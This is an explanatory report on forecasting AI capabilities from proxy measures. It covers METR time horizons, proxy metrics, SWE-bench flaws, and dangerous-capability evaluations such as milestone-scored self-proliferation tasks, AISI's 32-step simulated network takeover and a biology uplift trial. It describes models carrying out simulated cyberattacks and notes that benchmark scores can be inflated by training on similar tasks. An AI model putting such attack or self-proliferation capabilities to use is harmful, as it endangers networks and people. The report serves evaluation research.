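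The forecasters expected elicitation to add 33 points, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the extra attempts added only about five. One likely reason is that developers had begun training models to reason at length and work as agents, so a simple setup no longer held them back as much. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because nearly all the models behind their curves came from before that change.

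SWE-bench Verified also turned out to be a poor measure of the skill. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful test of coding ability. As The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed only these problems would score 84%, below the high forecast. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores. The backtest therefore shows how well the method predicted a benchmark score but doesn't show whether it could predict skill at fixing software.

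### Statistics from an expert's solution

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts an expert's written solution, to look for progress that benchmark scores miss. Koh and colleagues' finer score is similar but requires the expert model's probabilities, while this method needs only the text of the solution. The expert can therefore be a person or a model whose inner workings are secret.

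The model reads the solution without writing anything itself. At each token, the researchers record ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses and how uncertain the model is. They then average each statistic in eight ways that give more weight to different tokens:

proxy metric = sum of (weight × statistic) / sum of weights

This produces 80 metrics. One of them is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction matches the expert's token, with rare tokens counting for more. A model that can't finish a proof may still predict many of its steps correctly, which would raise its score on this metric.

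Patel and colleagues first used the metrics to rank 18 models from six families on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They chose or combined metrics using four of the tests, checked the ranking on the other two, and repeated this for all 15 ways of splitting the tests.

| Ranking method | Average rank correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
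| Koh and colleagues' method | 0.33 |
| One metric | 0.54 |
| Three metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 metrics combined | 0.81 |

The large gap between loss and the combined metrics is useful evidence that general skill at predicting text is a poor guide to which model reasons better. But the 0.81 figure has the same weakness as other proxies chosen by correlation. The researchers selected their metrics using a random 60% of the models, about 11, and then tested the ranking on all 18. With 80 metrics to combine, fitting the order of 11 models is easy. If the six tests rank models similarly, a formula fitted only to that order will also do well on the two held-out tests. Testing on whole model families left out of the selection would show how much of the result holds up.

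The second use was choosing training data. Patel and colleagues wanted to predict which of 25 collections of text would produce the best one-billion-parameter models. Their best metric, measured on tiny models, ranked more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to train the large models. Testing small models directly on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to do equally well. They picked that metric after seeing the results for all 80 metrics, so a developer choosing one in advance might do worse.

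They also tried forecasting accuracy later in training, using saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an openly available model. On ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they fitted the relationship between the metric and accuracy up to 80,000 training steps and tested it at 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for training computation, but the metric gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a science test, its forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from training computation was almost exactly right.

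In these experiments, the researchers followed one model through training. They have not shown that the method can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, and they haven't tried it on agent tasks. No single metric worked best everywhere, so a forecaster would still need scores from related tests to choose one.

Ranking candidate models is easier than predicting when an ability will appear. A correct ranking requires only that higher proxy scores go with higher target scores. Predicting the date also requires knowing how the target score changes with the proxy score and how fast the proxy score will rise. The best of Zhang and colleagues' 1.8-billion-parameter models finished training with a proxy score of 47.9 and scored 23.9 on T-Eval. The worst of their 7-billion-parameter models had a proxy score of 50.9 and scored 56.2. The proxies ranked the models within each size almost perfectly,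 but a developer who had trained only the small models could not have known that three more points on the proxy would come with 32 more on tool use.

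## Short tasks as a guide to long tasks

Zhang and colleagues' proxies ranked models well but did not show when tool use would reach a given level. A forecaster can get closer to a date by measuring every task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It summarises the result as a time horizon, the task length at which the model has a stated success rate. Short tasks, which models can already do, then serve as proxies for long ones.

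### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by timing people who do it. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes the 170 tasks behind METR's original estimates, which range from single steps on a computer to software problems and AI research projects. The people METR timed knew the field but not the task. A one-hour task is therefore one that takes a competent newcomer an hour, and someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner.

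METR then runs each model on the tasks, works out its success rate on each one, and fits a logistic curve, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* explains. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, and *b* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% on a task of length *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the chance is 80%.

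On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures give a *b* of about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length. On the same curve, the model has a 97% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour one. These lengths are human working times, and the model may finish a five-hour task much faster.

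Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR first put the doubling time at about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

### Two extrapolations in one forecast

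METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an even chance of completing tasks that take people about 12 hours. Reaching an even chance on a month's work, or about 167 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings of task length. That would happen in spring 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or in January 2027 if each takes 89 days.

This forecast extrapolates twice, from present models to future ones and from short tasks to long ones. The first step assumes that the doubling continues, and the second assumes that a month of work is just more of what METR's tasks contain. Either assumption can fail without the other. The trend could hold on METR's kind of task while models still failed at month-long projects, perhaps because those require someone to notice halfway through that the goal was wrong.

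People have gone wrong on the first step by expecting progress to slow too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team from Wharton that fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted that progress would level off. The next model released did better than they had forecast. For a trend whose causes nobody understands, the essay suggests assuming that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, that gives seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. But the answer depends on the starting date. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If the current trend began in 2024, the same rule gives a 50% chance that it ends within two years.

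### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for the second step in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however long it has been going. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then:

chance of success = *e*^(−λ*t*)

where λ is the failure rate. This is the independent-digit formula with minutes in place of digits. Success reaches 50% when λ*t* = ln 2, or 0.693, and 80% when λ*t* = −ln 0.8, or 0.223. Dividing one by the other removes λ, so for every model:

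80% horizon / 50% horizon = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32

By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. If Ord is right, a forecaster needs only one number per model to calculate its reliability on tasks of any length.

Several of METR's published results allow a test. The figures for o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models, come from a forum post by tdko.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon according to the rule | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
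|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

The rule overestimated the 80% horizon each time, and by more for each stronger model. Measurement error might explain some of this. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Applied to even the bottom of that range, the rule gives an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is still above the measured 27 minutes, though that measurement has a margin of error too.

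A forecaster working from short tasks to long ones would have made the opposite mistake. The next table compares the logistic curve through METR's two figures for Opus 4.5 with two constant failure rates, one matching the model's 50% horizon and the other its 80% horizon.

| Length of task | Logistic curve | Constant rate, matched at 4 h 49 min | Constant rate, matched at 27 min |
|---|---|---|---|
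| 1 minute | 97% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% | 46% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% | almost 0% |

The rule forecasts 9% success on tasks of nearly five hours, based on the model's record on 27-minute tasks, but the measured success rate was 50%. The rule also predicted far more success on GPT-3's longer sums than GPT-3 achieved.

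### Which assumptions could be wrong

The rule treats all minutes of work as equally risky, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose 16% of tasks at every length are impossible for a model, perhaps because they need a skill it lacks, and it has a constant failure rate per minute on the rest. Its 80% horizon would then be 0.09 times its 50% horizon, the same ratio as for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.32 if no tasks were impossible. The impossible tasks account for most of the 20% of failures allowed at the 80% level, so the model can reach that level only on quite short tasks. A modest mixture of tasks is therefore enough to make the rule fail, though this doesn't show that 16% is the right figure for Opus 4.5.

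A model can also recover from some mistakes, for example by running its code and fixing the errors that appear. If longer tasks offer more chances to check and repair work, success rates will fall more slowly with task length than the rule predicts.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If some tasks that METR lists at 30 minutes would take three hours, models will fail at them more often than at true half-hour tasks. Models will likewise succeed more often at tasks whose listed times are too long than at tasks that do take that long. These errors flatten the fitted curve and shorten the 80% horizon relative to the 50% one, even if the model follows Ord's rule exactly.

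The failure rate could also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues studied this directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They started with the formula for a constant failure rate, under which a model that gets each step right with probability *p* has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without a mistake.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed at 50% success |
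|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times longer, but looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing. GPT-3's 100% score on two-digit sums hid differences in the same way.

They then tested whether accuracy on each step stays constant. To avoid the need for planning and knowledge, they gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when small models were almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy on each step fell as the task went on.

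Long inputs were part of the cause. To look for another cause, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. They call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models still showed it, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, and Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432.

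If failures become more frequent as a task goes on, success stays high for a while and then drops sharply, so the 80% horizon should be more than 0.32 of the 50% horizon. In METR's results, it is less. This is compatible with the finding by Sinha and colleagues because they repeated one simple operation, while METR's long and short tasks are different jobs. A model may get worse during each job while the mixture of easy and hard jobs makes its overall success fall slowly with length. Reasoning models may also have little self-conditioning left. In either case, converting step accuracy on one simple operation into a METR horizon requires knowing how varied the tasks are and how often the model repairs its mistakes.

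### What happened to the forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one of more than about 40.

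Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Her original median implied one more doubling in the ten months after February, while her new guess implied three, or one about every three and a half months, which is close to METR's faster trend.

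In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, notes METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for anything longer, so its chart can't show whether a model has reached 24 hours, let alone 100. Cotra was probably right that her January forecast was too low, but METR may never be able to settle the question with the tasks she had in mind.

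The 80% horizon followed a different pattern over the same months. In August 2025, tdko took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of that year. Opus 4.5's 27 minutes that November seemed to confirm this. But according to Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only months behind the scenario. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in between, but a forecaster who relied on the 80% figures of 2025 would have seen almost no progress just before a ninefold rise.

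### Why the latest horizons are so uncertain

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models usually failed. Cotra reports that the suite contained only 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Human times for the long tasks are also more often estimated than measured.

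On Opus 4.5's curve, doubling the length of a task near the 50% point lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points. With 19 tasks, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 22 points either way. An estimate of the horizon from those tasks alone could therefore be more than four times too high or too low. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, calculated with the shorter tasks included, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

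Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that its estimates are usually uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, and by more for recent models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail at the same ones, but METR advises against drawing conclusions from a lead of 10% or 20%.

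The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. When METR moved to its revised suite, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Because the older models' estimates fell and the newer models' rose, the trend became steeper, although the models had not changed. *How to game the METR plot* points out that estimates in the range of a few hours, which mattered most in 2025, depended on just 14 tasks. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, and descriptions of them are public. A developer could train a model on similar exercises and lengthen its measured horizon without making it better at other long tasks.

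Adding longer tasks would help for a while, but Cotra questions whether length will remain a meaningful measure of difficulty. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but they can usually split a month-long software project, which in that sense may be little harder than its hardest part. She suggests that once AI agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make progress on projects of any size, though she doubts that this will fully work. The agents would also need to succeed more than 50% of the time. If a project has 20 parts and agents complete each one 95% of the time, all 20 will succeed only 36% of the time unless something catches the failures.

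### Estimating task length from model results

Timing skilled people on long tasks is slow and expensive. BRIDGE, the method that Liu, Gala and colleagues published in February 2026, estimates how long a task would take a person from which models succeed at it. It uses the same equation from item response theory as Truong and colleagues, which places each model's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale. The researchers fitted it to results from METR's tasks and several other benchmarks. They then used METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours:

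log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. The line accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time across METR's tasks. That is a good fit, though a high percentage is easier to get when tasks range from seconds to many hours.

A harder test applies the conversion to tasks that were not used to fit the line. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded human solving times, 92.3% of BRIDGE's estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. But the correlation was much weaker, accounting for only 45% of the variation. The estimates also rose in the right order across the four length categories of SWE-bench Verified. In both tests, BRIDGE did better than prompting Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the task descriptions.

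With this conversion, Liu and colleagues could estimate a horizon for any model from its benchmark results. A model's ability equals the difficulty of the tasks it completes half the time, and the line converts that difficulty into hours. They found that horizons doubled about every six months. They describe this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because the scale is based on METR's tasks and human times. BRIDGE also produced lower estimates than METR. It put the best model's horizon at roughly two hours and ranked Opus 4.5 at or near the top, while METR estimated nearly five hours for Opus 4.5.

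BRIDGE doesn't solve the shortage of very long tasks either. The researchers left out Cybench challenges that every model failed, much as Xu and colleagues did with their hardest questions. The method can remove the need to time people on tasks that some models complete, but forecasters still have to extrapolate to predict when models will first manage month-long work.

### Whether the horizons apply to real work

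METR's figures come mostly from software and research tasks. A later METR study found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. For example, Epoch AI's *Where's my ten minute AGI* reports that when the best models could do hour-long METR tasks half the time, AI systems completed only a little over 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use on which people needed a median of 112 seconds per task.

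Real jobs also differ from tests in the same field. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program scores them, while workplace goals may be vague and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. In November 2026, Naam argued that this makes the METR chart badly misleading about AI research. Using internal company data, he estimated that AI systems have an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools. He found that horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also argued that the gap was widening.

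*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports success rates by task length, so anyone who wants a horizon has to fit a curve. OpenAI published the data in September and updated them in November. The first two rows below are figures from the November update. The other two come from a logistic curve through those figures, which treats each range of task lengths as a single length near its middle.

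| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate matches Naam's 16 minutes, but it rests on two points and extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the lower range. The 80% horizon also barely grew, as he says, but the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, slightly faster than METR's original trend. The data support Naam's claim that real horizons are much shorter than METR's, but whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate a forecaster cares about.

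Part of the gap comes from how the two organisations count time. METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's lengths assume such an expert, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Another part comes from comparing real work with an extrapolated score. METR's highest measured 80% horizon, four hours for Mythos Preview, is only 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

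OpenAI's success rates are also less reliable than a benchmark score. In the September post, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the researchers excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The November figures are for work that agents completed on their own, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Such changes could distort the trend in either direction, since success rates rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and fall if they respond to better agents by giving them harder work. A single horizon for all research also hides wide variation between kinds of work, with success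 ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

METR had already acknowledged much of what Naam says about the difference between tests and real work. Its recent investigation of Anthropic is relevant to his other claim, that progress is much slower than forecast. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. Naam points to work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. A faster rise in general capability also doesn't show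 how long a research task agents can finish alone.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two small experiments that tested agents on real research more directly. Researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' submissions and rejected both. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, but according to the logs, the agents also dropped promising ideas after weak tests and stopped with over half their budget for AI use unspent.

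METR chose a research problem with a clear score, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* explains that METR looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. People needed about 16 hours of work to speed up training by 1%, at a cost of roughly $2,500. Across six models, the expenditure horizon ranged from zero to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, far more than the 16 minutes in Naam's estimate. The two figures measure different things, since the 22 hours comes from comparing costs, while the 16 minutes requires success four times out of five. In the contest, timing the training run shows whether an idea worked, but most research tasks have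 no equivalent test.

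## Dangerous abilities: partial cyberattacks and written biology tests

Evaluators often can't test the most dangerous abilities directly, so they use proxies. Attacking a company's network without permission is illegal, and nobody should ask a novice to make a dangerous virus to find out whether a chatbot helps. Safe versions of these tests are slow and expensive. For example, the laboratory trial in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took eight weeks and 153 participants.

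The link between proxy and target is also harder to check for dangerous abilities than for arithmetic, where a forecaster who predicts five-digit addition eventually sees the five-digit scores. Evaluators hope never to see a real attack, so they check their proxies against safe but more realistic tests, such as a simulated network or a laboratory exercise with harmless materials, which are themselves proxies.

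### Milestone scoring

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to estimate very small chances of success. Some of their tasks tested self-proliferation, such as whether an agent could set up its own infrastructure or acquire resources. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. Evaluators split a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They start the agent at each milestone with the earlier work done, measure how often it passes, and multiply the pass rates to estimate its chance of finishing the whole task.

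Suppose a task has three milestones and an agent passes each one 10% of the time. It will finish the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, so there is a 90% chance that a hundred full attempts will all fail. If the agent tries each milestone separately a hundred times, it will pass each one about ten times.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten multistep tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, running each full task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell within the method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success, which is worse than overestimating it when the ability is dangerous. Agents sometimes reached the right answer by a route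 that the milestones didn't allow for.

Phuong and colleagues also estimated success rates for milestones that a model never passed. An expert read several possible next actions, ranked by how likely the model was to take them, and picked the first that would help. If that was action number *i* on the list, they assigned the step a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Even the model's first choice gets only 1/2, so an agent whose first choice is always right would get an estimate of less than 1 in 1,000 on a ten-step task. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little relation to actual success rates and were always too low.

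A low chance of finishing a task in one try can also become a high chance over many tries, depending on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones and can make 40 attempts in total, each at a single milestone. Its chance of finishing is about 0.3% if every failure sends it back to the start, but 58% if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

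*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to one of the 2024 results. Two Gemini models had failed all ten unaided runs at each of a task's four milestones. This record implies, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent doesn't improve between attempts and does no better from the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones.

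### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI starts every run at the beginning and counts how many steps the model completes, instead of testing each milestone separately.

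According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs but never finished the whole attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish it, in three of its ten runs.

A forecaster who had only the average of 16 could have turned it into a chance of finishing by applying the independent-digit formula to steps and assuming that a run ends at the first failure. If the chance of completing each step is *p*, then:

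average steps completed = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²

chance of finishing = *p*³²

Opus 4.6's average of 16 gives a *p* of 95.3% and about a 22% chance of finishing, which predicts about two finishes in its ten runs. It finished none, but that would happen 9% of the time if the estimate were right, so the result is only weak evidence against the formula. Mythos Preview's average of 22 gives a 46% chance of finishing, and it completed three of its ten runs. A model with a true rate of 46% would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

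Both models finished less often than the formula predicts. This could be chance, or some steps could be much harder than others. In the invented cases below, a run still ends at the first failure.

| Difficulty of the steps | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Every step succeeds 95.3% of the time | 16 | 22% |
| Step 17 succeeds 10% of the time, the others 99% | 16 | 7% |
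| Step 17 is impossible, the others certain | 16 | 0% |
| Step 17 succeeds 50% of the time, the others 99% | 21 | 37% |

The first three rows have the same average, so a forecaster can't work out from the average alone how often a model will finish. In the last row, a new model improves only at the hard step from the second row. The average rises by five steps and the chance of finishing rises fivefold.

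Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the increase in the average therefore came from the three runs that finished. This fits a hard stretch around the middle of the attack, although ten runs per model are too few to establish it.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) recommends looking for such bottlenecks, which it defines as stages that are significant hurdles for an attacker. The researchers asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. A forecaster could use estimates like these to judge whether a model has completed the hardest stage or only the easier ones before it.

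A bottleneck can also hide skills that a model already has. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control technology. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well the model could attack the industrial part.

A failed step doesn't necessarily end a run, because the model can try again until it uses up its budget of 100 million tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that three of the five models they studied on The Last Ones were still completing more steps as they approached that limit. A 16-step average therefore describes a model's performance with a particular budget, and someone willing to pay for a longer run might get further.

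The 16-step average gave a useful warning. AISI reported the first complete attack about two months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in three of ten. The newer Mythos version also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten. The difference between six and three finishes on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that this version was stronger.

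Even a completed run is only a proxy for a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Trends on shorter cyber tasks

AISI also uses narrower tasks that test particular cyber skills. It calculates time horizons from them much as METR does, usually at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

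In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it didn't depend on one unusual release. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Extending the trend from there gives a horizon of about 29 minutes by April 2026 at the slower rate, or 45 minutes at the faster one. But Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat off the trend line, but that can't explain the difference. AISI had not presented its curve as a prediction, and it says it is too early to tell whether the two models are an exception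 or the start of a faster trend.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. Lyptus tested ten security professionals and found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI and Lyptus agree that progress has sped up, but both estimates depend on how long experts take to do the tasks, and AISI timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks.

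Both new models are close to perfect on AISI's longest narrow tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest every time within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time without the limit. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. These results no longer show how far models differ on harder work, such as the 32-step attack, where both models still fail many of their attempts.

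### Written biology tests and a laboratory trial

In biology, evaluators have often used written tests as a proxy for the practical help a model could give. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lennart Justen, *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, in which leading models beat experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory methods and troubleshooting. These scores raised concern that a chatbot could guide a novice through work that normally takes years of training.

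Hong and colleagues tested that concern between June and August 2025. They recruited people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

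The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The one-person difference is no evidence that the models made people perform worse. But the result is far from what experts and experienced forecasters predicted in a companion survey. They expected completion rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them.

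Because so few people finished, the trial can rule out a large absolute gain from the models but not a large relative one. A standard calculation from the nine successes puts the gain at no more than about seven percentage points, which excludes the 15 points that the forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

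The researchers also combined data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models would make a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is about an 86% chance that language models help at all, but a very large improvement is unlikely.

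Language models looked more helpful when measured by partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the language-model group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. The language-model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. As with the simulated attack, getting further through a process didn't reliably mean finishing it. A forecaster who used step counts as the proxy would have concluded that language models were clearly useful, even though there was no benefit when only completed sequences were counted.

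Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the scores on written tests didn't carry over to the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Laboratory work also depends on practical skills that are easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made mistakes, often giving incorrect genetic sequences to participants who were trying to assemble DNA.

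People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, which suggests that encouraging novices to ask more questions would not have helped much. Better training might have helped, since participants received only four hours of instruction in using language models and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image. The trial therefore measures how much help these novices got from the models, which may be less than the models could provide.

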